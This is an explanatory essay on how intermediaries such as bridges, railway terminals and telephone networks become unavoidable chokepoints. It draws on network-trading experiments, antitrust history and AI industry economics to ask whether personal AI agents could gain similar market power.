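# How infrastructural intermediaries become unavoidable, and how AI systems could become chokepoints

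## What an infrastructural intermediary is, and where AI systems stand between people and services

An intermediary is a person, firm or system through which two other parties deal with each other, such as an estate agent. Most intermediaries hold little power, because the people on either side can find another or deal directly. A homeowner who dislikes an estate agent's commission can hire a different agent or sell the house privately. A few intermediaries have been much harder to avoid. For a time, whole industries had to use certain railway terminals, telephone networks, airline booking systems and payment messaging systems, and the owners could set terms for everyone who depended on them. Economists, regulators and campaigners now ask whether AI systems could end up in the same position.

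An infrastructural intermediary is one that many different activities rely on as a shared, standing service. A card payment network, for example, handles payments for groceries, train tickets and charitable gifts. The grocer, the railway and the charity all assume it will remain available, and a change in its fees affects all of them at once.

A chokepoint is a position whose controller can block, charge for, monitor or set conditions on what passes through it. Whoever controls the only bridge into a town, for example, can close it, charge a toll, record who crosses, or turn back lorries above a certain weight. Not all infrastructure is a chokepoint. A city's street grid serves everybody, but a driver who finds one street closed can take another.

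Regulators tend to prefer the word gatekeeper, meaning a firm that other businesses must go through to reach their customers. A phone's app store is a familiar example, since developers usually have to accept its rules to get their programs onto the phone. The European Union made gatekeeper a legal category in its Digital Markets Act of 2022. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes gatekeepers under the act as ubiquitous platforms that give other companies access to end users. Euronews (2026) reported that, as of May 2026, the European Commission had applied the label to seven companies and 23 of their services. The companies were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft and Booking. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a 2026 white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, points to one reason. The act works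 from a fixed list of service types, such as search engines, browsers and virtual assistants. A company whose AI product fits none of them cannot be labeled a gatekeeper for that product, however many people use it and even if other businesses must go through it to reach their customers.

### Callon's scallop researchers

The sociologist Michel Callon studied people who made themselves unavoidable with much less than a bridge. *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows three marine researchers who wanted to save the scallops of St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany. Stocks at nearby Brest had almost disappeared, and those in the bay were falling. The researchers had visited Japan, where growers hung fine net bags in the sea so that scallop larvae could attach themselves inside and grow out of reach of predators. Nobody knew whether the French species, *Pecten maximus*, attached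 itself to anything.

At a conference in Brest in 1972, and in the reports around it, the three researchers used that gap to argue that other groups needed their work. The fishermen wanted a lasting income, fellow scientists wanted to know more about a neglected animal, and the scallops, which Callon deliberately treats as a party like the others, had to survive. The researchers argued that all of these goals depended on first answering the question they were working on, "how do scallops anchor?" Callon calls such a position an obligatory passage point, meaning a place that others accept they must pass through to get what they already want.

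Callon breaks the process into four overlapping stages. Problematisation means defining other people's problem so that they need you. Interessement, from the Latin for "to be between", means weakening their ties to anyone who defines the problem differently. Enrolment means getting them to accept the roles they are offered. In mobilisation, a few representatives come to stand for many others who stay silent. In his study of scallop fishing, about a hundred larvae caught in nets represented all the scallops in the bay, and a handful of delegates represented the fishermen. By November 1974, three people in a conference room could speak for both the scallops and the fishermen.

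It did not last, and in the following years the nets came up empty. One Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen dredged the protected reserve where the young scallops were growing, despite what their delegates had agreed. Colleagues, the laboratory's director and the organisations paying for the work grew sceptical.

Callon chose this single case to try out a vocabulary, so it is not evidence of how often such positions collapse. The researchers owned no bridge that others had to cross and had no contract with the fishermen, who lost nothing immediate by walking away. The researchers kept their position only as long as others believed they needed the laboratory to reach their own goals. Infrastructure usually has more to keep people in place, such as cables, contracts and stored records, which keep working even after people stop believing they need the intermediary.

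### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

People call a service unavoidable in at least three senses, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

In network theory, a critical intermediary is one that lies on every available route between two parties. An example in the AI industry is the single company that makes the lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economic study of the industry's supply chain, argues that the danger is losing this input altogether. A higher price would matter much less, because such inputs make up only a small share of the finished product's cost.

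More often, other routes exist but are too expensive, too slow or not good enough. The bypass cost is how much worse the next-best route is in money, time or quality. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a customer that has fitted its data, workflows, security procedures and staff training to one supplier's systems. The customer can easily contact competitors, but moving to one may still take a year's work. This kind of unavoidability is a matter of degree and varies by user; for example, a bank with its own engineers can get around a supplier that a small shop cannot.

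A rule can also require people to use a particular intermediary. A tax office may accept returns only through its own website, or an employer may tell staff to use only one AI tool. The provider's position then depends on whoever wrote the rule, and it can end when the rule changes, even if the service is as good as before.

The distinction matters because each cause has a different remedy: building a second bridge, making the existing detour cheaper, or repealing the rule. At least six large firms released personal AI agents in 2026, so no single agent is unavoidable for lack of an alternative. If one does become hard to avoid, the more likely cause will be the cost of the alternatives or a rule requiring its use.

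### The layers of the AI industry

Companies build AI products in layers, each of which relies on the ones beneath it. The bottom layer is chips, specialised processors that perform many calculations in parallel. The next is cloud computing, in which firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with these chips and rent out their use. Model providers use this computing power to train models, which are mathematical systems with billions of internal values. Training adjusts those values until the model can produce text, images or computer code. The top layer consists of the products people use directly, including AI assistants, which answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language, and AI agents, which take actions such as buying or booking for a person or firm.

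The line between assistants and agents is blurred, and most products on sale in late 2026 act as both. ICLE distinguishes them by initiative. An assistant reacts to a prompt, while an agent can start actions itself, operate other software and change course as it goes. Other writers use the words almost interchangeably. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, for example, define an advanced assistant as an agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for its user (2024 paper, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, 2026).

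Google works at every layer. It designs chips, rents out computing, trains models and sells an assistant. A small developer may work only at the top. *AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, lists what such a developer needs: a model, good data, and inference, which is the computing that runs a trained model each time somebody uses it. The developer can use another company's model, so starting an agent business is easier than training a model from nothing. Growing the business is harder, because the developer has to reach users whom larger firms already reach through their own phones, browsers and office software, and the inference bill rises with every request.

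Akimitsu compares the layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squared market shares of every firm in a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of leading models about 1,150, although the Autorité, looking at agents, finds that three firms hold more than 84% of the market. Advanced chip packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, scores 8,100, and lithography scores 10,000. Akimitsu concludes that the debate over competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry.

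That is a fair point about supply, but a lithography firm can only withhold machines. It does not see what a person asks for or decide which grocer gets the order. A model provider, as Marciniak notes, can define which uses are acceptable and which software may connect. The owner of an assistant can also decide which shops, newspapers and public offices the assistant will deal with, and in what order it presents them. The layers that matter most for who stands between people and services are therefore models and the assistants and agents built on them.

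Chips and cloud computing still matter to that question, because model providers depend on suppliers too. Marciniak warns that several competing models may run on the same cloud service or the same make of chip. A person choosing among ten assistants may then depend on the same supplier whichever one they pick.

### One interface for everything

Today a person orders groceries in a supermarket's app, reads news on a publisher's site, renews a passport on a government page and writes to friends through a messaging service, each with its own owner and rules. If one AI assistant handled all of these tasks, the person would speak or type only to the assistant, which would deal with the services. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, calls such an assistant a universal digital intermediary and regards building one as the goal of every large AI company.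 Colville writes as an advocate, and the article presents *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that wants governments to step in.

In *AI assistants*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Smakman (2024) recorded that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Anthropic and OpenAI had all said they meant to build assistants that would mediate their users' entire digital experience. Smakman found little evidence at the time for the benefits the companies promised.

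Two years later, the products exist. According to Colville, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026. By November, the agents on sale were Muse (Meta), Dots (OpenAI), Copilot (Microsoft), Grok Bot (xAI), Duet and Spark. OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, first to subscribers on two of its paid plans. *OpenAI Dots Take on Meta Muse and Grok Bot* (Blake, 2026) describes agents that keep working in the background while the user does something else. Each agent has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, reported that they connect to the workplace messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams, with text messages to follow.

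None of these is a universal intermediary yet. Early users have had agents book restaurants and tennis courts, compare health insurance plans and register them with new doctors. When the Autorité published its opinion in July, agents that complete a purchase were not yet available in France, and AI agents supplied less than 5% of the traffic to shopping sites. The Autorité thinks the figure could reach 20 to 25% by 2030.

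### From adoption to power

Intermediaries tend to become unavoidable in stages. First, people adopt a service, usually because it is good. Then the alternatives get worse or disappear. For example, a rival loses customers and stops investing, a shop closes its telephone line, or an office stops printing the paper form. After that, the owner can impose terms that would once have made users leave. A service that has reached only the first stage can have a billion users but little power over them.

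Alternatives can survive widespread adoption when people can switch easily or use several services at once. Colville, though alarmed, accepts that the risks are lower in a market where users can easily change agent. ICLE doubts that AI markets must tip, with users choosing one provider because others already have. One person gains little when another starts using the same model, whereas a telephone network is worthless without other subscribers. ICLE also observes that OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have grown as they did if the established platforms could simply have extended their dominance into AI. Their growth is good evidence that newcomers could enter the market, but it tells us less about whether users can leave an agent that has stored a year of their purchases and messages. The Autorité expects those stored histories to make switching difficult. Bruegel thinks the outcome still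 depends on regulatory choices that Europe is making now.

Even when users have no alternative, the owner cannot always set its own terms. A water company is the only supplier on its pipes, but in many countries a regulator caps its prices. According to Marciniak, people's rights are most at risk when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and the people affected cannot get an effective review. Disclosure rules and a right of appeal can address the last two problems even if the provider still has no competitor.

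Agents could also weaken existing intermediaries. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), a machine-learning conference paper, contrasts agents that serve a platform with agents that act for their users, and suggests that users' agents could cut out the intermediary entirely. A shopper whose agent checked every store directly would have less need of a marketplace such as Amazon's. But the shopper would still rely on the agent, and its owner's power would depend on how easily the shopper could switch to another agent.

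## Why lying on every route gives an intermediary power

In *Trading in Networks*, Choi, Galeotti and Goyal (2013) worked out how much intermediaries, such as the owner of a town's only bridge, can charge in any network of routes. They tested their answer on students in London.

In their model, some pairs of traders in a network can deal directly and others cannot. One trader is picked at random as the buyer and another as the seller. The good is worth 1 more to the buyer than to the seller, so a trade creates a surplus of 1. A buyer and seller with no direct link need a path through other traders, who act as intermediaries. The intermediaries all know the whole network and who wants to trade, and each posts a price for passing the good along at the same time as the others. The buyer and seller use the path with the lowest total price, as long as that total is no more than 1. Intermediaries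 on that path collect the prices they posted, and the others earn nothing. The buyer and seller keep the rest of the surplus.

Suppose a farmer can send grain to a baker through either of two mills, but only one haulier delivers to the baker. The haulier is on both paths and is therefore a critical intermediary. Neither mill is critical, because the grain can go through the other one. The haulier is critical because of who can deal with whom, regardless of anyone's prices.

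### Which prices can last

A set of prices is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no intermediary could earn more by changing its own price while the others keep theirs. With a single intermediary on a single path, the only stable price is 1, because a higher price would stop the trade and a lower one would earn less.

Two intermediaries who each offer a complete path of their own end up charging nothing. If both charged 0.40, each would get the trade half the time, and either could win it every time by charging 0.39. The same temptation exists at every price above zero. (The model assumes that passing the good along costs the intermediary nothing.)

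Choi and colleagues proved that in every network, whenever prices are stable and trade takes place, the total price is either 0 or 1. A total in between is unstable because some intermediary could earn more by changing its price. Suppose the cheapest path costs 0.60, and consider an intermediary on it that charges more than 0. If every cheapest path runs through this intermediary, it could charge slightly more without losing the trade. If another equally cheap path avoids it, it could charge slightly less and win the trade for certain.

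If an intermediary is critical, meaning it lies on every route, the charges along a route can't total 0, because that intermediary could always charge a little and keep the trade. So if trade happens at all, the intermediaries take the whole surplus. In one stable outcome, the critical intermediaries divide the surplus of 1 among themselves and the other intermediaries charge nothing, because buyers and sellers would go around any of them that tried to charge.

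Without a critical intermediary, the theory allows more than one result. Suppose six traders sit around a table, and each can deal only with the people on either side. The buyer and seller sit opposite each other, with two intermediaries between them on the left and two on the right. It is stable for all four intermediaries to charge 0, because if one raised a price, the trade would go round the other side. It is also stable for the left pair to charge 0.50 each, taking the full value of the trade, while the right pair charge 1 each. If one trader on the right cut their price to 0, the right-hand path would still cost 1, so neither trader on the right can profit by acting alone. For the same reason, it is stable for all four to charge 1, in which case nobody trades.

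### The laboratory test

The theory could not settle which of these outcomes people would reach, so Choi and colleagues ran an experiment with 240 students at University College London in 2012, using six kinds of network. Each student played 60 rounds, with a new position and new partners every time. Each trade was worth 100 tokens, and students received £1 for every 60 tokens they earned.

Four of the networks were rings of four, six, eight and ten people, which offer two paths between any buyer and seller and never contain a critical intermediary. The other two had critical intermediaries. In the "ring with hubs", each member of a ring of six students was linked to extra traders, played by a computer, who could reach the others only through that member. The "clique with hubs" had the same outer traders, but all six students could deal with each other directly, so there was in effect only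 one path between any buyer and seller.

The intermediaries' share of the surplus in the last 20 rounds was as follows.

| Network and paths | Intermediaries' share |
|---|---|
| Ring of four, no critical intermediary | about 5% |
| Larger rings, no critical intermediary | mostly 10 to 20%, nearly 30% in one case |
| Ring with hubs, two paths, no critical intermediary | about 28% |
| Ring with hubs, two paths, at least one critical intermediary | 62 to 83% |
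| One path, one critical intermediary | 88% (clique), 99% (ring with hubs) |
| One path, two critical intermediaries | 96% |

In their introduction, Choi and colleagues summarise these results as fees of 80 to 100% of the surplus with critical intermediaries and mostly 5 to 20% in the rings. The range with critical intermediaries is wider than that, because these intermediaries took less when part of the journey had competing paths. Even in those cases, they collected between 67 and 80% of all the fees. Students in the rings had to learn to compete. In the larger rings, fees started at 40 to 50% of the surplus and fell over the rounds. Trade always took place in the rings and about 95% of the time in the networks with hubs.

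In the published article, Choi, Galeotti and Goyal (2017) still treat criticality as the principle that organises prices and the division of the surplus. But fees were low in small rings, and they can be high in other networks where nobody is critical. *Trading in Complex Networks* (Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2019) reports the same game played in networks of 26 people, none of them critical. In networks with random links, the cheapest path cost an average of 28 out of 100. In "small-world" networks, where most links are local and a few are long shortcuts, it cost 77, and trade failed in almost a third of rounds. Players tended to raise their price after rounds in which they earned something and lower it after rounds in which they did not. In computer simulations based on that habit, fees were lower in networks with more paths that shared no intermediary, so routes that run through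 the same few people are less useful as alternatives than separate routes.

Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2007), in *Structural holes in social networks*, divide the surplus more evenly. The buyer, the seller and each critical intermediary get equal shares, so a lone critical intermediary gets a third and two get half between them. Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2020), in *Brokerage*, present the earlier pricing experiment as support for roughly this division. The 2013 figures do not fit it, since lone critical intermediaries took 88 to 99%. An equal split is more plausible where the parties can bargain than where the intermediary posts a price that the others can only accept or refuse.

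### Bypass cost and the highest toll

In the model, a path either exists or does not, and paths differ only in price. Real detours are usually also slower or less convenient, and the model can easily be extended to include these differences.

Suppose a farmer's delivery to a town is worth 100 and the only way there is across a private bridge. The owner can charge up to 100. If the council then opens a free ford upstream that costs the farmer 15 in time and wear on the cart, the farmer will take the ford whenever the bridge toll is above 15. The most the owner can charge therefore falls from 100 to 15, although the farmer may never use the ford. If the council charged 10 for the ford, the owner could charge up to 25. In general, the highest toll is the value of the trade or the full cost of the next-best route, whichever is smaller.

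The bridge owner can charge only up to the bypass cost of the people who still pay the toll, and market share is a poor guide to that cost. At a toll of 14 the bridge carries all the traffic and has a monopoly by market share, but its owner has far less power than when there was no ford. The owner can also earn more with a smaller market share. Suppose ten farmers each have a delivery worth 100. Using the ford means 15 worth of trouble for five of them and 60 for the other five, who have heavier carts. A toll just under 15 brings in nearly 150 from all ten, while a toll just under 60 brings in nearly 300 from the five with heavy carts.

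The same arithmetic applies to the customer Marciniak describes, who would need a year's work to move to another AI supplier. The current supplier can charge more than its competitors, by up to the cost of that work, before the customer would save money by switching.

### Two critical intermediaries on one route

Suppose the farmer must cross the bridge and then go through a private tunnel, with no way around either. The delivery is still worth 100, so the two owners together can take up to 100. The model does not determine how they divide it. Tolls of 50 and 50 are stable, and so are 90 and 10, because an owner who asked for more would push the total above 100 and lose the trade. The students in this position settled on about 50 each. They also lost some trades by asking for too much, which lone intermediaries never did. In the networks with hubs, 6 to 12% of trades fell through when there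 were several intermediaries on the path.

Opening the ford now does not help the farmer. The bridge owner can charge no more than 15, but the tunnel owner can raise the tunnel toll to 85, so the farmer still keeps nothing. The same could happen with AI products. If agents could reach customers only through one maker's phones, competition among agents might lower what they charged shops but leave the phone maker free to charge more.

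If users value the crossing differently, which the model leaves out, separate owners can even charge more in total than a single owner would. Suppose that 100 − *P* farmers cross at a total toll of *P*. A single owner of the bridge and tunnel would earn *P* × (100 − *P*), which is highest at a toll of 50, with 50 farmers crossing. Separate owners each earn most by charging half of what remains after subtracting the other's toll from 100, so both charge about 33. The total toll is then about 67, only about 33 farmers cross, and the owners together earn about 2,200 instead of 2,500. Economists call this double marginalisation. Merging two links on the same route can therefore lower the toll, whereas merging two rival routes tends to raise it.

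### The railway terminals of St. Louis

A group of railways in St. Louis carried out both kinds of merger. In 1912, twenty-four railway lines ended at the city, about half on the Illinois side of the Mississippi and the rest on the Missouri side. Few railways could afford their own bridge over so wide a river, and steep hills behind the city left little room for new track.

The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912) describes a time when railways had three ways to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis. The Wiggins Ferry Company carried railway cars by boat, and trains could also use the Eads Bridge or, from 1890, the Merchants' Bridge, each with its own connecting lines. No crossing was critical as long as the others stayed independent.

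In 1889 the financier Jay Gould and a group of railways formed the Terminal Railroad Association to buy up terminals and run them as one system. The Association began with the Eads Bridge, the union station and the lines connecting them to the railways. Congress had tried to keep the Merchants' Bridge independent by barring shareholders in other bridge companies from owning its stock, but Congress later repealed the ban and the Association took control. When the Rock Island railway tried to buy the ferry company to get its own way into the city, the Association's owners bid against it. The bidding drove up the share price until the two sides settled. The Rock Island became a joint owner of the Association, and the Association got the ferry company. Fourteen railways now controlled every practical way across the river or into the city's business districts.

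Both bridges remained open to any railway on equal terms, but a train could reach them only over connecting track. The companies that owned the track stood, in the Court's words, "just outside the gateway, and none could enter, though the gate stood open", without accepting the companies' terms.

The owners' contract made a fourth crossing unlikely. Each owner promised to use the Association's facilities forever for all its traffic across the river, and together the owners controlled about a third of the country's railway mileage. Anyone who built a rival bridge would have had to do without those customers. Each owner appointed one director, and another railway could become an owner only if every director agreed, so each owner had a veto. Outside railways seem to have used the terminals at the same charges as the owners, but the contract gave them no right to do so.

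The contract set charges to cover costs, and the Association never paid a dividend, even though the model predicts very high tolls. The Court suspected that the owners profited indirectly, by holding debt of the companies they had absorbed. A simpler explanation is that the owners supplied most of the traffic, so a high toll would have fallen mainly on them.

Shippers complained most about an extra charge, called the "arbitrary", on goods that started within about a hundred miles of the city and crossed the river. The Association waived it for traffic to or from one district, apparently because railways could carry those goods over a toll bridge at Memphis instead. This is what the bypass calculation predicts, though it is a single example. The Association also waived the charge for goods from East St. Louis, across the river, which put manufacturers in St. Louis itself at a disadvantage.

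The four judges who first heard the government's case split evenly and dismissed it. The Supreme Court reversed them in April 1912. It accepted that a shared terminal could be a great public benefit and that combining terminals was not illegal in itself. But at St. Louis, geography left no other reasonable way in, and only some of the railways that had to use the system controlled it. The Court held that the combination violated the Sherman Act of 1890, both as a restraint of trade and as an attempt to monopolise it.

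The government wanted the Court to break up the combination, but the Court gave the railways 90 days to propose a new contract and could still order a break-up if they failed to agree. The contract had to let any existing or future railway become a joint owner on equal terms, or use the terminals without owning a share at a cost as close as possible to the owners' own. It also had to drop the promise to use the Association forever. The owners had to apply the extra charge equally or abolish it, and stop billing goods to East St. Louis and then again for the rest of the journey. The district court would settle disputes about access, while the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, kept its power over rates. In the final decree in *United States of America vs. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis*, Judges Sanborn, Hook and Smith (1914) added that the court could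 admit a railway while its dispute was pending if the railway put up security. Without that rule, the owners could have kept a newcomer out for years by litigating.

In the model's terms, the Association was as critical after the ruling as before. The Court changed who could share in its control and removed one barrier to a new crossing, but it did not bring back the three competing routes. Reiffen and Kleit argue in *Terminal Railroad Revisited* (1989), a working paper from the Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau, that the owners had not shut out rival railways and that the case was simply a monopoly made by merging competitors. The opinion gives this view some support, since outside railways were using the terminals and the Court relied more on the owners' power to exclude than on examples of exclusion. If Reiffen and Kleit are right, equal access did not address the main harm,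 because every railway could pay the same high toll and pass it on to shippers. Only the regulator or a new bridge could lower the toll. Lawyers nevertheless built a wider doctrine of "essential facilities" on the case.

### What the model leaves out

The model's intermediaries can choose only their price, but a real owner can also let the service get worse. If going around a bridge costs 15, its users will put up with a toll of 15, or with a toll of 5 and delays that cost them 10, and a regulator who watches only the toll will miss the delays. The model also leaves out owners who refuse some users or monitor what they carry. The St. Louis owners' veto over new members mattered even though they charged outsiders no more than themselves.

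The network in the model is also fixed, whereas people who dislike a toll can try to build another route. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, traders form links partly to earn fees and partly to get around others who are trying to become intermediaries. An earlier draft, Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), mainly found that these efforts can still end in a star, with one trader in the middle of every deal. There may also be too few newcomers. *Trading Networks and Equilibrium Intermediation* (Kotowski and Leister, 2018) shows that when intermediaries are free to enter a market, fewer do so than would be best for everyone, because those at one stage of a chain depend on those at the next. The builders of the Merchants' Bridge depended on others in this way, since their bridge was useless until somebody laid track to both ends.

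In *Brokerage*, Choi and colleagues let groups of 50 people build their own networks, in which both sides paid to keep each link. Under one rule, only critical intermediaries, those on every path between two traders, earned fees. People then kept about two links each and formed long loops, which left almost nobody critical and earnings nearly equal. Under another rule, everyone on the shortest path between two traders shared the surplus, even if other paths existed. People first made many links, then dropped most of them and connected to whoever was already earning the most as an intermediary. That person had an incentive to accept and ended up with more than 12 times the median earnings.

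## How scale and network effects leave one or a few providers

At St. Louis, a wide river and steep hills made it hard to build another crossing. In many other industries, rivals easily build alternatives, yet after some years most customers use one or two providers. Economists explain this with economies of scale, network effects and learning from user data. All three can favour the largest provider, but they work differently, and an industry can have one without the others.

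Economies of scale lower a provider's cost per customer as it gains customers. Suppose that developing an AI model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $20 a year. In its first year, a provider with 100 million customers spends $30 per customer, while one with 10 million spends $120. The smaller provider may be unable to match the larger one's price even if it has the better model.

A network effect makes a product more valuable to each customer as more people use it. The effect is direct when users want to reach each other, as with telephones, where every new subscriber is one more person to call. It is indirect when it works through another group, such as game developers. The more people own a games console, the more studios write games for it, so each owner has more to play.

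Learning from user data improves the product. A search engine can record which results people click and rank those results higher next time. The largest provider's advantage from this depends on how soon the improvement levels off. If a million clicks improve the rankings nearly as much as a billion, a much smaller rival can be almost as good.

### How a market tips

In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed that people choose a network partly by how large they expect it to become. The same products can therefore lead to different outcomes, depending on what people expect.

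Suppose an incumbent's service is worth 10 to each user and a better entrant's is worth 12. Each service is also worth 0.2 more for every percentage point of users it has. When everyone uses the incumbent, its service is worth 10 + 20 = 30 to each user, and the first person to switch gets only about 12. If everyone switched together, each would get 32. Nobody wants to switch first, so the incumbent keeps its users even though its service is worse.

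If the incumbent has *s*% of users, its service is worth 10 + 0.2*s* and the entrant's is worth 12 + 0.2(100 − *s*). The two are equal when *s* is 55, which is the tipping point in this market. At a share of 60%, the incumbent's service is worth 22 and the entrant's 20, so users move to the incumbent, which widens the gap. At 50%, the values are reversed and the incumbent loses its users in the same way.

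The result depends heavily on how strong the network effect is. If each percentage point adds only 0.02, the incumbent's service is worth 12 even when everyone uses it. That is no more than the entrant's service is worth with no users, so the better service wins once a few people have moved.

Connecting the two services also removes the incumbent's protection. If users of either service could reach users of both, each user would gain the full 20, and the choice would be between 30 and 32 from the start. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose such compatibility, even when the public would benefit, while firms with small networks tend to want it. Multihoming, or using several providers at once, also helps the entrant, which can then win users without persuading them to leave the incumbent.

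Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) explains how luck can decide which technology takes the market, even if another would have served people better. Suppose engineers value technology A at 10 and B at 8, farmers value them the other way round, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Engineers and farmers arrive in random order. If chance puts A more than 20 adopters ahead, farmers also start choosing A, and B gets no more adopters.

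### Telephone companies that refused to connect

The American telephone industry had a strong direct network effect, and for about two decades many towns had two unconnected networks. Bell, the group of companies led by AT&T, had a monopoly until its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Bell had reached little of the country by then, according to *Universal Service in Telephone History* (Mueller, 1994). In 1895 there were about 252,000 telephones for 69 million people. Nine in ten telephones were used for business, and only about 3% of places with fewer than 2,500 inhabitants had an exchange.

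Over a thousand new telephone companies, known as independents, opened between 1894 and 1898. Bell refused to connect them to its lines. *Universal Service*, a history of the period (Mueller, 1997), found that by the end of 1897 most organised independents did not want to connect with Bell either. So someone with a Bell telephone could not call a neighbour who subscribed to an independent.

The tipping example might suggest that the independents had no chance, since they started with about 5% of telephones. The figures that Mueller collected show something else. (The independents' telephone numbers for 1894 and 1897 are estimates, and the shares are calculated from the totals.)

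| Year | Telephones on Bell's network | Telephones on separate networks | Separate networks' share | Towns of 5,000 or more with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 266,000 | 15,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 1897 | 415,000 | 100,000 | 19% | 23% |
| 1902 | 1.40 million | 0.97 million | 41% | 55% |
| 1904 | 2.40 million | 1.35 million | 36% | 60% |
| 1907 | 3.96 million | 2.28 million | 37% | 57% |

One reason is that most people wanted to call others nearby, so a network's size mattered less than who was on it. In the mid-1890s, Bell's 500 subscribers in Quincy, Illinois, could call Springfield, 102 miles away, but nobody else in their own county. Independents connected the surrounding farms and market towns, and Quincy's merchants paid for private lines to reach those places. A second reason is that most customers had never had a telephone, so independents did not have to persuade them to leave Bell.

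Competition also made telephones cheaper. The average monthly charge for local service fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900. Indianapolis had 2,286 subscribers in 1898, when the city authorised a second company. By 1906 the new company had 9,354 and Bell had 7,670, so customers of either one could reach at least three times as many subscribers as before, even though the city's subscribers were now split between two networks.

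Businesses bore most of the cost because they needed two telephones and two subscriptions to reach all their customers. A Chicago newspaper asked in 1899 what use a half-price service would be "if one has to have two telephones". AT&T made the same complaint in its 1909 annual report, quoted in Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition*, and added that competition did not benefit the public. But Mueller reports that a study AT&T carried out that year found 11.2 telephones per hundred people in 27 cities with competition and 8.2 in 12 cities without it. The covering letter to AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, attributed part of the difference to lower prices.

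### How Bell prevailed

Bell's first effective response was to link its lines to independents in places where it had no exchange of its own, which enlarged its network and kept their subscribers out of the rival network. It also bought competitors, such as the independent exchange in Detroit in 1900.

Many independents were short of money by then. They had promised cities very low prices, sometimes fixed in their permits, and had paid dividends out of money they later needed to replace worn-out equipment. They also found that the cost per subscriber rose as an exchange grew, which is the opposite of an economy of scale. The pull towards a single local network therefore came from subscriber demand, not lower costs. By 1906 independents in St. Louis, Cleveland, Pittsburgh and other cities were asking for price rises of 20 to 50%.

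In 1907 Vail began to campaign for "one system, one policy, universal service". According to Mueller, "universal service" then meant one network on which all subscribers could call each other, and Bell used the phrase to argue for a regulated monopoly. Bell promised in the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913 to open its long-distance lines to independents and limit its purchases of competitors, but local networks continued to merge. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921, which let competing telephone companies combine with regulators' approval, completed the consolidation. Many independents survived as the only telephone company in their own area, connected to Bell.

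The network effect explains why customers and cities eventually wanted one system, but not the timing, because Bell's and its rivals' shares hardly changed between 1904 and 1907. Bell needed connection agreements, purchases and finally a change in the law to become dominant. Many historians treat the refusal to connect as an abuse by Bell, but Mueller argues that it made both sides race to build lines into small towns, since each could offer customers only the people on its own network.

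### AI training costs

AI models have the same cost structure as the $1 billion example. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) separate the large fixed cost of creating a general model from the smaller cost of adapting it to a particular use and the cost of answering each request. They cite estimates that the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. The same model can plan a holiday or check computer code, so its owner can spread the fixed cost over many markets.

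Rising development costs reduce the number of AI providers only if revenue does not keep up. Suppose customers together pay $10 billion more than it costs to serve them. If developing a competitive model costs $1 billion, there is room for ten equal providers. If the cost rises to $5 billion, there is room for only two, unless that $10 billion surplus also grows fivefold. Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or revenue would grow faster. They think rising costs contributed to the fate of three start-ups in 2024, including Inflection AI, whose founders and most of whose staff went to Microsoft under a $650 million licensing deal.

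They also give xAI as an example of successful entry. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-rated models in a ranking based on users' votes. It had to spend a great deal, but it did not need an existing base of chatbot users. This is an important difference from the telephone, although it helps only entrants with very rich backers. According to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, the five largest American technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026.

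Economists draw opposite conclusions from the cost of answering AI requests. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?* summarises a 2025 article by Chiara Farronato and three economists from a consultancy. They argue that providers have to charge because each request uses computing power and energy, so an entrant can compete on price instead of facing a dominant free service. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, think the same cost favours firms like Google, which makes its own chips and can subsidise AI with its search profits. These views can both be true, because a small entrant can undercut a rival that has to cover its costs but will struggle against one that can afford to lose money for years.

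### Learning from users and from the models themselves

Conversations with users can help a provider train its next model, and the OECD lists this among the reasons early leaders might stay ahead. According to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard's summary of her essay, the law scholar Elettra Bietti considers concentration in AI almost certain because models depend on large datasets and huge amounts of computing power.

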